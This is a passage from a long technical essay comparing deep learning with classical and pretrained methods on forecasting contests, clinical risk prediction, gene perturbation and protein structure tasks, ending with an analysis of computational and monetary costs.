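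*Forecasting with sktime* (2020), which reran parts of M4, offers some evidence that the length of a series matters too. On the hourly series, which had at least 700 values each, simple machine learning methods outperformed the statistical ones and came close to the M4 winner. But hourly data also tends to have strong daily rhythms, which may be easier to learn than the movements of a yearly series.

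### M5

M4 gave entrants little beyond the past values, and some practitioners doubted that its series were typical of business forecasting. M5, held in 2020 on the contest website Kaggle, used real sales data from Walmart, along with prices and a calendar of events. *M5 accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2022) describes 42,840 series. Of these, 30,490 recorded the sales of one product in one shop, and the rest were totals. The product histories covered a little over five years, which gives up to 59 million daily sales figures for training.

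This time a pure machine learning method won. It was a simple average of several LightGBM models (boosted trees), and its error was roughly 20% lower than the best benchmark's. Almost all of the top 50 entries used LightGBM, but the third-placed entry instead averaged 43 neural networks. Trees also dominated a parallel contest on estimating forecast uncertainty, according to *Forecasting with trees* (2021).

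Entrants had turned the series into a table, with columns such as last week's sales, the average over the past month, the price and the day of the week. This suited trees because each column has its own meaning, and the entrants had already found useful features in the raw series. Data scale alone does not explain the result, since tens of millions of examples should then have been enough for deep networks to win.

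Trees dominated the rankings, but this may exaggerate their advantage. Top entrants favoured LightGBM because it was fast and used little memory on such a large dataset, according to Packt's *Examining the 4th place solution’s ideas from Monsaraida*. If most of the losing teams also used LightGBM, its share of the top 50 is weak evidence of its accuracy. Neural networks took third place, which suggests that they could compete when someone put in the effort.

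### Linear models against transformers

Around the same time, researchers were building increasingly complex transformers to forecast hundreds of steps ahead. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng et al., 2022) compared them with a model it called "embarrassingly simple." It predicts each future value as a weighted sum of past values, with no hidden layers. To forecast the next 96 hours from the last 336, it needs 336 × 96 = 32,256 weights, far fewer than a typical transformer.

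One variant subtracts the latest value from the inputs and adds it back to the forecast, which helps when the level of a series has shifted. Another splits the series into a smooth trend and a remainder and fits a linear model to each. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (2024) describes these models as comparable to the transformers and sometimes better. Zeng and colleagues argued that attention, the operation a transformer uses to compare its inputs, is poorly suited to time series because it does not by itself account for their order. Transformers add position information separately, but some of the order may still be lost.

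Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that the linear model has limited capacity and struggles when a series suddenly changes its behaviour. Later in 2022, Nie and colleagues introduced PatchTST, a transformer that takes in stretches of a series instead of single time points, much as a vision transformer takes in patches of an image. It did better than the linear models on most of the same datasets. Other researchers responded with improved linear models, including one that works on the frequencies in a series.

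The benchmark also drew criticism. Its 36 tasks come from only nine datasets, each reused with several forecast lengths. Shchur and colleagues cite complaints that some of these datasets are too similar and that the test conditions are unrealistic. The linear models' success therefore shows that the extra complexity of the 2022 transformers was not justified on these datasets. It is weaker evidence about forecasting in general, and no evidence about pretrained transformers, since all of these models were trained from scratch on one dataset at a time.

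### Pretrained forecasting models

Pretrained forecasting models also train across series, but they learn from large collections of other series, real or synthetic, and then forecast a new one without retraining. Shchur and colleagues compared them with older methods on fev-bench, which has 100 tasks from 96 datasets in areas such as energy, retail and health. The table shows how much lower each method's error was, on average, than the error from repeating the last season's values. A range forecast gives several possible values with their probabilities, and a point forecast gives only one value.

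| Method | Type | Range forecasts | Point forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | pretrained network | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| TiRex | pretrained network | 42.6% | 30.0% |
| Chronos-Bolt | older pretrained network | 38.9% | 26.5% |
| TFT | network trained on each task | 32.2% | 20.5% |
| CatBoost | boosted trees trained on each task | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| Statistical ensemble | average of classical formulas | 20.7% | 16.4% |

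All the pretrained models in the main comparison beat the best of the other methods. Without pretraining, the network beat boosted trees on range forecasts but lost to them on point forecasts, so deep learning by itself had no clear lead. Boosted trees also did much worse in this benchmark than in M5. One likely reason is that M5 entrants spent months designing features for a single retailer, while the data for a benchmark of 100 tasks has to be prepared mostly automatically.

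On 42 tasks with time-varying inputs such as prices or weather, Chronos-2 reduced the error by 47.0% when it could use those inputs and by 40.9% when it could not. Most pretrained models did not use them. On the 35 tasks with several related series, using the series together raised Chronos-2's score by only 0.6 points. Whether additional inputs carry new information about the future evidently matters more than how many there are.

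Unlike a contest, fev-bench uses public data, which developers may have included in pretraining. Shchur and colleagues ask developers to report any overlap, then replace the affected results with those of Chronos-Bolt. When they instead dropped ten of the affected tasks and one model with too much overlap, the ranking of the remaining models didn't change. But both approaches rely on developers to report overlap honestly, and Shchur and Ansari also helped develop Chronos-2, which ranked first.

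Models pretrained on tables can also forecast, because a time series is easy to rewrite as a table with one row per date and columns for the calendar and any other known inputs. In September 2026, Prior Labs reported results on fev-bench in which TabPFN-3.5 beat TabPFN-TS-3, a version of TabPFN made for time series, although TabPFN-3.5 had no additional training on time series.

### Recent Kaggle winners

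For years, teams that fine-tune pretrained networks have won most Kaggle contests on images and text. In contests on tabular data, winners often combine networks with boosted trees. For example, Chris Deotte won an April 2025 contest on predicting how long people listen to a podcast episode. NVIDIA's *Grandmaster Pro Tip* describes his method. He ran 500 experiments and kept 75 models, including boosted trees and neural networks. Some predicted the listening time directly, while others predicted a ratio or a remaining error, or filled in missing episode lengths.

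Deotte then combined the 75 models by stacking. Each model made predictions for rows left out of its training, and these predictions became the input columns for a second set of models. Deotte averaged the second set's predictions to get the final answer. This result does not show whether trees or networks are better on tables, because the winning entry needed only to contain models that made different mistakes. A company that used this system would have to maintain all 75 models and retrain them as listeners' habits changed, but the contest score included no penalty for that.

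## Studies in medicine and biology

A hospital may record hundreds of facts about each patient but see only a few dozen cases of a disease, and its records may omit much of what decides the outcome. A genetics experiment can measure almost every gene in a cell but cover only a few hundred conditions. Studies of such data can show whether having many inputs is enough to favour deep learning.

### Predicting illness from patient records

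Clinical prediction models use data such as age, blood tests and earlier diagnoses to estimate a patient's risk of an outcome, like death in hospital. The traditional method is logistic regression. Most studies score models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

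*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 predictors. The team checked 282 comparisons for five signs of bias, such as selecting variables for only one of the methods or tuning a model on the patients later used to test it.

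Machine learning had no advantage over logistic regression on average in the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, but it had a clear lead in the 137 with a high risk. Differences were measured on the scale ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)). If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, the average difference corresponds to a machine learning AUC of 0.75 in the low-risk comparisons and 0.81 in the high-risk ones. The 95% confidence interval for the low-risk group runs from about 0.71 to 0.78, so a modest difference in either direction is possible.

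The review by Christodoulou and colleagues is weak evidence about deep learning, because its "machine learning" category includes decision trees and random forests. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, only three clearly used more than one hidden layer. The review also excluded images, signals and other high-dimensional data. Seven of the included studies had more than 100 predictors, and the median difference in AUC across their 23 comparisons was −0.005, slightly in favour of logistic regression. All 23 comparisons had a high risk of bias, which was usually associated with better scores for machine learning.

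Christodoulou and colleagues suggest that machine learning works best when the signal is strong relative to the noise, as in handwriting recognition, and that clinical problems often lack this property. Suppose half of all patients have a 10% risk of an illness, the other half have a 30% risk, and nothing in the records distinguishes patients within each half. A model that assigns every patient the correct risk has an AUC of only 0.66. Logistic regression can reach that AUC with a single yes-or-no variable recording which half a patient belongs to, and no neural network can exceed it.

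Later reviews cover narrower subjects and disagree. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviewed models that predict when reopening a blocked brain artery will not help a stroke patient. Regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83, while machine learning and deep learning models had a mean of 0.81 with a much wider spread. *Clinical prediction rules for cognitive outcomes post-stroke* found 0.79 for regression and 0.88 for machine learning. These are averages over different studies with different patients, so the differences may not come from the methods.

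*Prediction models for progression and outcomes in degenerative cervical myelopathy*, a review on a spinal cord disease, reports AUCs of up to 0.93 for machine learning models, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for a regression model with three predictors. Other researchers had confirmed the regression model on separate groups of patients, but nobody had done this for the machine learning models. One machine learning model used 1,032 measurements from scans but had only about 80 cases, or 0.08 per measurement.

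### Learning curves for disease onset

*Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction* (John, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test that included deep networks. The models predicted which people would develop dementia within five years or lung cancer within three, and which patients with depression would be diagnosed with bipolar disorder within one year. The researchers trained logistic regression, XGBoost, a ResNet and a transformer on six databases, then tested them on those and five others from North America, Europe and Asia. The inputs were age, sex, a score for overall illness, and yes-or-no columns for the past year's diagnoses and prescriptions.

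Counting patients greatly overstates how much there was to learn from, because most people never develop the disease:

| Database | People (dementia) | Dementia cases | People (lung cancer) | Lung cancer cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optum health records, US | 7,811,078 | 306,923 | 5,987,928 | 5,937 |
| General practices, Netherlands | 186,767 | 3,094 | 249,294 | 520 |
| Columbia University hospital, US | 92,610 | 2,499 | 45,765 | 21 |
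| Ajou University hospital, South Korea | 54,723 | 587 | 77,256 | 41 |

On held-out patients from the same database, the four methods did not differ significantly. On other databases, logistic regression and XGBoost did better than the networks. That gap came from models trained on the four smaller databases; the methods performed about equally well when trained on the two largest.

John and colleagues trained each method on growing subsets of the data and plotted AUC against the number of cases. The classical methods levelled off with fewer cases than deep learning did. On the largest dementia datasets, all four methods converged, with the ResNet's AUC slightly lower. The curves for lung cancer and bipolar disorder were still rising at the largest number of cases, so they do not show whether the methods would converge or cross with more data.

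Two methods converge when their errors level off at the same value. If the network's hypothetical learning curve from earlier were 10 + 500/√n instead of 2 + 500/√n, its error would be 15% at 10,000 examples, compared with 11% for the classical method. At a million examples, the errors would be 10.5% and 10.1%. More data would keep narrowing the gap, but the network would never overtake the classical method.

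John and colleagues tuned the networks on the full training sets and reused those settings on the smaller subsets, because retuning would have taken too long. This may have made the networks look worse on the smallest subsets. The yes-or-no columns also put the networks at a disadvantage by removing the order of events, which a transformer can use. For example, a prescription for memory problems means something different before a head injury than after it. John and colleagues think that keeping the order, adding laboratory results or pretraining on large collections of records might improve the networks. Their result therefore applies to medical histories already converted into tables that leave out the order of events.

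### Pretrained models on clinical tables

Tabular foundation models do not need thousands of cases from the task itself, which could be an advantage in medicine. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve established methods on twelve tasks, most of them about cancer. The datasets had 788 to 139,528 patients and 15 to 1,877 columns. TabPFN had a higher AUC than the best established method on two tasks and a lower one on ten, but most of the differences were below 0.02.

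The comparison favoured the established methods because Shaktah and colleagues picked the best of the twelve for each task after seeing the test results, whereas someone choosing in advance would sometimes pick the wrong one. The team also replaced missing numbers with −9 for every model, although TabPFN can handle missing values itself. Their confidence intervals account for variation in the training sample but not in the test patients, so some of the small differences may be due to chance. It is fairer to say that the two sides performed about equally than to report a score of ten to two. Of the 21 earlier clinical studies they list, seven favour TabPFN, seven favour other methods and seven give mixed results.

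Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, tested ten models on eight datasets from one Chinese hospital and put TabPFN and CatBoost in the top group. Logistic regression was often close, with an AUC of 0.785 on one dataset compared with 0.786 for CatBoost. Most networks trained from scratch gave unstable results. One of them, TabNet, had an AUC of 0.350 on one dataset, which means it ranked pairs of patients wrongly more often than correctly. A score that far below chance points to a fault in the training or setup, so it should not count as the limit of what such networks can do.

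Results on large hospital databases are less favourable to pretrained models. In *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability*, Brima and Atemkeng (2026) found that TabPFN-2.6 and TabICL ranked highest on emergency visits to a Boston hospital, while XGBoost ranked highest on eICU, a database of about 200,000 intensive-care stays in many US hospitals. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that XGBoost also beat the later TabPFN-3 on eICU, scoring 0.792 to 0.759, but that TabPFN-3 was ahead on a diabetes table, 0.842 to 0.828. These results resemble those in *Beyond IID*, where pretrained models did worse on very large tables and on tables where whole groups, such as hospitals, were held out for testing.

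### Predicting the effects of altering genes

Clinical tables usually have tens or hundreds of useful columns, while gene-activity datasets have thousands. In recent years, several teams have pretrained networks on data from millions of single cells, hoping to repeat the success of language models. One proposed use is to predict how a cell responds when an experimenter raises or lowers a gene's activity. Laboratories cannot test every combination of these changes, so they could use accurate predictions to choose which experiments to run.

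Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five pretrained models, including scGPT and scFoundation, and two other deep models, GEARS and CPA. Their first dataset came from an experiment that raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in human leukaemia cells, then measured the activity of 19,264 genes. They trained the deep models on all the single-gene changes and half of the pairs, then tested them on predicting the results for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits.

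They compared the deep models with two deliberately simple baselines. One always predicted no change. The other added the effects of the two single changes on a logarithmic scale:

effect of A and B together = effect of A + effect of B

If raising gene A increases a third gene's activity by 1.2 units and raising gene B reduces it by 0.5, the additive prediction is an increase of 0.7. This baseline used no data on pairs, yet it had a substantially lower error than every deep model. The main test measured error over the 1,000 most active genes. Tests with other choices of genes and with a correlation measure led to the same conclusion.

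One reason is that most effects are close to additive. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that a pair's effect on a gene clearly differed from the sum of the individual effects in 5,035 of 124,000 possible cases. Biologists are most interested in this 4%, but none of the deep models identified these cases better than the no-change baseline. The models rarely predicted synergy, where the joint effect exceeds the sum, and were usually wrong when they did. For most genes, three of the pretrained models gave nearly the same prediction whichever genes the experimenters had altered.

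### Genes that nobody has altered before

The second test asked for the effect of altering a gene that was absent from the training experiments. Adding known effects is impossible here, so the team used two other baselines. The simpler one predicted the average result of all the training experiments. The other was a linear model with this formula:

activity of gene i after altering gene j = average activity of gene i + gᵢ W pⱼ

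Here gᵢ is a list of 10 numbers describing the measured gene, pⱼ is a list of 10 numbers describing the altered gene, and W is a 10 by 10 table of weights. Both lists are computed from the training data with a standard method for summarising correlated columns. Genes with similar lists get similar predictions, so the model can estimate the effect of altering a new gene from its resemblance to others. None of the deep models consistently beat either baseline on three datasets.

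Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then put the pretrained networks' descriptions of genes into the linear model. With descriptions from scGPT or scFoundation, the linear model beat the average but did not consistently beat the version that learned its descriptions from the training data, so pretraining on millions of ordinary cells had added little. A linear model whose descriptions of the altered genes came from similar experiments on another type of cell consistently did best. Pretraining therefore helped when the earlier data came from the same kind of problem.

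The team used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and ran most models with their default settings. It asked the models' developers to check its code, which reduces the risk that it misused the models. Other groups have reached similar results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found that a simple method beat the leading deep models. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as three established deep models on ten datasets.

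### Replies about scoring and newer models

Some replies argue that the scoring is at fault. *PerturBench* (2024) objected that earlier tests, including a preliminary version of the one by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, used only squared error. The published version of that test added correlations and found the same overall result. *Diversity by Design* (2025) makes the stronger objection that some common measures reward a model for predicting the average response every time. Such a model scores well but cannot show how one gene differs from another. The paper proposes measures that give more weight to the genes that respond.

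Huber, Anders and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) explained in a talk that each choice of which genes to score has drawbacks. With all genes included, noise can obscure the signal. The most active genes may be irrelevant to the question, and scoring only the genes that changed most leaves out those that a model should have predicted would stay the same. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, notes that pretrained models do better on some newer measures and considers the matter undecided.

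Statistical tests can also mislead. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, point out that many methods predict one set of gene activities per experiment, which researchers then copy into many rows as if each row were a separate cell. The copies do not vary, so tiny differences look statistically significant. With this taken into account, a random forest performed best of eight methods across six datasets. Its inputs came from Gene Ontology, a catalogue biologists have compiled of what each gene does.

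*The Delta Gap* (2026) scored models by how well the predicted changes correlated with the measured ones. GEARS scored 0.076 and the best deep variant 0.207, and a simple linear baseline beat all the deep models. Averaging the results of the training experiments that seemed most similar gave 0.211. Choosing those experiments using the true answers raised the correlation to 0.592. Part of that increase may come from matching noise, but it suggests that the training data contains useful examples and that the models have trouble identifying which ones apply to a new gene.

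TxPert, a newer deep model, is meant to supply this missing knowledge through curated maps of how genes are related. Valence Labs' *Grounding Perturbation Prediction in Biological Knowledge* reports that TxPert beats existing models on pairs of genes and works on cell types that were not in its training data. The paper also says that common benchmarks have exaggerated progress in the field. Deep learning may yet gain a lead here, though with the help of knowledge that people have collected about genes.

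### Why thousands of genes were not enough

Most of the 19,264 measurements are values for the model to predict. A model may also take the activity of thousands of genes in an unaltered cell as input, but within one cell type this input is much the same for every experiment. The experiments differ mainly in which gene the experimenter altered.

The number of cells is also misleading. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* uses two datasets of more than 170,000 cells each, which cover only 1,092 and 1,543 alterations, an average of at least 110 cells per alteration. Measuring more cells with the same gene altered makes the average response more precise, but a model that predicts the effect of altering a new gene still has only about a thousand examples to learn from.

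The order of the genes in the data is also arbitrary, so neighbouring entries may be unrelated, unlike neighbouring pixels. Genes affect one another through complex networks, but a model has to learn those connections from a few noisy experiments or take them from a source such as Gene Ontology. Without structure to exploit, a model with extra inputs again faces the curse of dimensionality.

### Medical images and protein structure

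In the same fields, deep learning has clearly outperformed classical machine learning on images. John and colleagues mention that ResNets have matched health professionals in detecting disease from medical images. The CAMELYON16 contest gives a more direct comparison with other methods. Entrants had to use microscope images of tissue to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Deep convolutional networks were used in 25 of the 32 entries, including all of the top 19, and the best entry had an AUC of 0.994 (Ehteshami Bejnordi et al., 2017, *Diagnostic Assessment of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Lymph Node Metastases in Women With Breast Cancer*).

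The training set had only 270 slides, far fewer than the number of patients in most of the clinical tables above. But a slide can contain a billion pixels, enough for about 15,000 patches of 256 by 256 pixels, and experts had outlined the tumours, so each slide provided thousands of labelled examples. Patches from the same patient were not fully independent, since they share the same tissue and staining, but a convolutional network can use the fact that a tumour cell looks much the same wherever it appears on the slide.

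Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. AlphaFold 2, a deep network from DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that its median error in a 2020 contest was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Leading rivals also used deep networks, so this gap does not measure the lead over classical methods.

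AlphaFold 2 also uses related sequences from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in space. Biologists had known this for years and had used classical statistics to find such pairs. Combining this uncertain evidence into one consistent shape was harder, and the network learned to do it from the roughly 100,000 proteins with known structures. A protein of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs, so each structure contains far more information than a yes-or-no diagnosis.

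| Problem | Usable arrangement of inputs | Examples | How far the inputs determine the answer | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia from flattened records | little | up to 307,000 cases | weakly | classical, with networks level on the largest data |
| Effect of altering a new gene | little in the list itself | about 1,000 to 1,500 alterations | uncertain, with noisy measurements | linear models, or forests with known gene functions |
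| Cancer in tissue slides | pixels | 270 slides, thousands of patches each | strongly | deep networks |
| Protein structure | sequence and related proteins | about 100,000 proteins | strongly | deep networks |

The number of examples seems unlikely to be the main difference, since the dementia study had more cases than there are known protein structures and the networks still did not outperform classical methods. The arrangement of the inputs and the low noise both favoured deep learning on slides and proteins, but because these problems differ from the others in both respects, the comparison cannot show how much each factor contributed.

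*How AI Can Advance Mathematical Biology* notes that classical methods continue to do well where the available measurements are already informative. Medical records consist largely of such measurements, because people chose to record age, diagnoses and blood pressure for their medical value. Age alone accounts for much of the risk of dementia, so a network has little left to learn. There was no equally good list of measurements for recognising a tumour from its pixels.

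## The cost in computation

When two methods are about equally accurate, as they are on many clinical tables, the choice between them may depend on cost, which includes training, tuning, prediction, and the hardware and staff to run the system. The table shows roughly how the computation needed for training and prediction grows, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Training | One prediction |
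|---|---|---|
| Linear model | rows × columns × passes through the data | columns |
| Boosted trees | rows × columns × trees × depth of each tree | trees × depth |
| Network trained from scratch | examples × weights × passes through the data | weights |
| Pretrained network that takes the labelled rows as input | none on the task itself | weights, plus comparisons with the training rows |

For a table with 20 columns, a linear model needs 20 multiplications per prediction. A set of 500 trees, each six levels deep, needs at most 3,000 comparisons, and a fully connected network with a million weights needs about a million multiplications. Once trained, these three models can make predictions without the training rows, but TabPFN still needs them.

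Training a network takes about three times as many operations per example as running it, because backpropagation adds about twice as many operations as the forward calculation. Convolutional networks use each weight many times per image. Hestness and colleagues counted 1,111 operations per weight for each training photograph, compared with 149 per weight for each training example in a translation network.

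Tuning multiplies the computation needed for training. The procedure in *Beyond IID* normally trains 200 models for one table, because it tries 25 configurations and trains each one eight times, holding out a different part of the training data each time.

### From data to computation

A learning curve shows how much data a lower error would take, and the cost of training turns that into computation. For translation, the exponent of 0.128 that Hestness and colleagues measured means about 225 times as much data for half the error, and the network has to grow along with the data. If the number of weights grows as n^k, where n is the number of examples, training computation grows as n × n^k:

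- With k = 0.5, the network grows 15-fold and computation grows 225 × 15 = 3,375 times.
- With k = 1, the network grows 225-fold and computation grows 225 × 225 = 50,625 times.

Hestness and colleagues explain why k should lie between 0.5 and 1. If k were above 1, the network would grow faster than the dataset, and one might as well store the data. If k were below 0.5, theory suggests that the network would run out of capacity. Their 2019 paper reports k = 0.68 for translation, where halving the error takes about 9,000 times the computation. For images, k is 0.57, and halving the error takes only about nine times the data and 34 times the computation.

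These figures are based on the assumptions that the power law continues without a plateau, more data of the same quality exists, the number of passes through it stays the same, and nobody finds a better method in the meantime. Another assumption is that computation per example is proportional to the number of weights, which Hestness and colleagues confirmed for networks with more than 30 to 100 million weights.

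The same paper projected that, for a network to reach the accuracy experts wanted, one pass through the data on a single graphics processor of the time would take 84 days for images, about 44 years for translation and 9,600 years for predicting text one character at a time. Using many processors shortens the time but does not reduce the total computation. In a case study of word prediction, 1,024 processors could complete a pass in about six days, but communication between them reduced each processor's useful speed from 46% of its peak to 34%.

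### Estimates from published models

Flexible models need more computation even when they use data efficiently. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) simulates a linear problem in which only 10 of 1,000 columns matter. A model restricted to the right 10 columns needed 15 examples to reach a certain accuracy, while a model using all 1,000 columns needed 1,500 examples. Adding an L1 penalty to the larger model cut this to 175 examples but reduced computation much less, because the model still had to process all 1,000 columns. A model with nine of the right columns and one wrong one did well at first and then levelled off, as a classical method does when its chosen features miss part of the problem.

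Thompson and colleagues argue that the number of weights in a deep network has to grow at least in proportion to the number of examples, n, so training computation grows at least as n². The error of a statistical estimate generally falls no faster than 1/√n, so halving it takes at least four times the data and 16 times the computation. Computation therefore grows at least as the fourth power of performance, where performance is the inverse of the error.

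"The Computational Limits of Deep Learning" uses 1,058 papers to examine how computation has grown in practice. Few of those papers reported the number of operations, so for most tasks the study estimates computation from the processors used and the training time.

| Task | Power | Computation needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 4 | 16 times |
| ImageNet, from operations per image | 9 | 512 times |
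| ImageNet, from processors and time | about 14 | about 16,000 times |
| Question answering | 7.7 | about 200 times |
| Object detection, translation and finding names in text | around 50 | about 10^15 times |

The 95% confidence interval for the power in the first ImageNet estimate runs from 7 to 13.9, which corresponds to between 128 and about 15,000 times the computation. Even the lower end is well above the 34 times implied by the learning curves of Hestness and colleagues. One likely reason is that they increased the data and the network together, while many of the published ImageNet models were trained on the same 1.2 million photographs. Enlarging a network without adding data brings smaller gains. Wrong labels would also raise the estimated power, because no amount of computation removes the errors they cause.

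Extending these trends, Thompson and colleagues estimated that reducing the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times the computation and cost about $100 billion. An exponential formula, which fitted the existing data about equally well, put the cost at 10^19 dollars. They did not expect anyone to pay either sum. The two estimates differ too much for either to be a useful forecast, so the measured trend is better evidence than the extrapolation.

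### Better algorithms and cheaper hardware

One objection is that computation keeps getting cheaper and algorithms need less of it. Thompson and colleagues found that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power. Recent estimates, mostly for language models, are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of twofold to sixfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a factor of three for algorithms and adds that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year.

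Together, the factors of 3 and 1.3 make a given result 3.9 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a 512-fold increase in computation would cost no more than the original training run within five years, and a 9,000-fold increase within seven. However, developers have used the savings to train larger models. According to the safety report, computation for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If hardware improves by only 1.3 times a year, spending on those runs nearly quadruples annually.

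Users who train small networks may gain much less from better algorithms. An earlier study estimated that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed the main innovations from a small transformer and measured how much extra computation it needed. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the total was still below a hundredfold with others from the literature included.

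Most of the remaining gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs, an older kind of network for text, at a modest accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They extrapolate that the switch to transformers and a better balance between data and model size account for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The networks they trained had at most 29 million weights, so the figures for large models are uncertain. But a hospital that trains a small network on 10,000 rows should not expect the computation it needs to have fallen 22,000-fold.

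### Measured times on tables

Prior Labs lists training and prediction times for TabArena, measured on a machine with 24 processor cores and one graphics processor. These are medians for the 15 tables with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows:

| Method | Training and tuning, seconds per 1,000 rows | Prediction, seconds per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, default settings | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 132 | 0.13 |
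| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | 132 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost, default settings | 2.47 | 0.01 |
| RealMLP, tuned and averaged | 1,720 | 1.67 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1.06 | 0.40 |

Boosted trees with default settings train in seconds on ordinary processors, but tuning LightGBM takes about 450 times as long as training it once. TabPFN-3.5 is used without tuning, but it takes three times as long to make predictions as a single tuned LightGBM model. It is still faster at prediction than an average of several LightGBM models, because all of them have to run for every prediction.

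The comparison slightly favours the pretrained models. Prior Labs removed some overheads from the pretrained models' timings, such as reloading the network for each fit, but kept the benchmark's original timings for trees and ordinary networks. However, the benchmark puts TabPFN at a disadvantage by fitting every method on eight subsets of the training data, which TabPFN does not need.

Once a table has more than about 128,000 training rows, TabPFN's time grows with the square of the number of rows, so a million rows take about 61 times as long as 128,000. Boosted trees would need about eight times as much computation for the same increase if the number and depth of the trees stayed the same. For TabDPT, another pretrained model, testing on a million rows would have taken eight million runs of the network, so *Beyond IID* left it out of the comparison on the largest tables.

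A service that receives one case at a time can reduce the delay by caching. TabPFN-3.5 processes the training rows once, stores the intermediate results in the graphics processor's memory and reuses them, so each new prediction takes well under a second. The stored results occupy that memory for as long as the service runs. Commercial use of TabPFN-3.5 also requires a paid licence, while LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost are free.

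### A break-even example

Suppose a company has 50,000 training rows. Before rounding, the tuning time for LightGBM is 131.56 seconds per 1,000 rows, so tuning takes 50 × 131.56 = 6,578 seconds, or nearly two hours. Preparing TabPFN takes 53 seconds. After that, LightGBM saves 0.27 seconds on every 1,000 predictions. The two methods have used the same total time after

(6,578 − 53) / 0.27 ≈ 24,000 thousand, or 24 million predictions

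If the company tunes again before making that many predictions, TabPFN takes less time. In practice, a company might tune once a year and only refit the model each week with the same settings. If a refit takes as long as default training, it needs about 15 seconds, less than TabPFN's 53. The number of predictions per year at which LightGBM becomes cheaper is then:

| How often the company tunes | Both machines cost the same per hour | TabPFN's machine costs four times as much |
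|---|---|---|
| Once a year, with weekly refits | 17 million | LightGBM is cheaper from the start |
| Every week | 1.26 billion | 225 million |

The second column of figures matters because TabPFN needs a graphics processor and LightGBM does not, though the factor of four is made up. The example leaves out accuracy, on which TabPFN-3.5 was well ahead in this benchmark. It may also overstate TabPFN's prediction times for very large batches, since the network can process the training rows once for a whole batch.

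CatBoost is more competitive with TabPFN because its default settings already work well. It takes 124 seconds to train on the same table and 0.01 seconds per 1,000 predictions. Its total cost therefore falls below TabPFN's after only about 180,000 predictions, even if both run on machines that cost the same.

All of these amounts are small. Tuning LightGBM every week would use about 95 machine-hours a year, which probably costs less than a day of an engineer's time. For a table of this size, preparing the data and checking the model are likely to matter more than computation.

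### Cost per million texts

The differences are larger for text, where a language model may have billions of weights. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* gives costs per million texts at January 2026 prices. The study fine-tuned DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which are small pretrained networks, on the task and gave the two language models only instructions.

| Model | Film reviews: cost | Film reviews: F1 | News topics: cost | News topics: F1 |
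|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | $12 | 92.7 | $6 | 94.1 |
| RoBERTa | $33 | 94.8 | $10 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o | $843 | 96.1 | $276 | 87.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1,175 | 96.5 | $440 | 91.4 |

The small networks ran on two rented processor cores with 2 GB of memory, at $53 per million seconds. DistilBERT took 0.108 seconds per news article, or $5.73 per million articles. GPT-4o read about 106 tokens per article at $2.50 per million tokens and wrote one token at $10 per million, or $276 per million articles. The DistilBERT figure assumes the machine is always busy and excludes training and labelling. Newer language models have different prices, so the cost ratio between the two kinds of model will have changed, and the newer models may also be more accurate.

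The study did not include a word-count classifier. If such a classifier took a thousandth of a second per text on the same machine, a million texts would cost about five cents. That speed is an assumption, but energy measurements support the ranking of models by cost. Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, classified public comments on where Germany should store its nuclear waste, using 189 for training and 189 for testing. Energy use varied by more than six orders of magnitude between models. A linear model on TF-IDF features, here counts of short character sequences, used the least energy and was more accurate than several large language models. A linear model on features from a small pretrained network was the most accurate. The large language models were given no training examples, so fine-tuning might have narrowed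 the gap.

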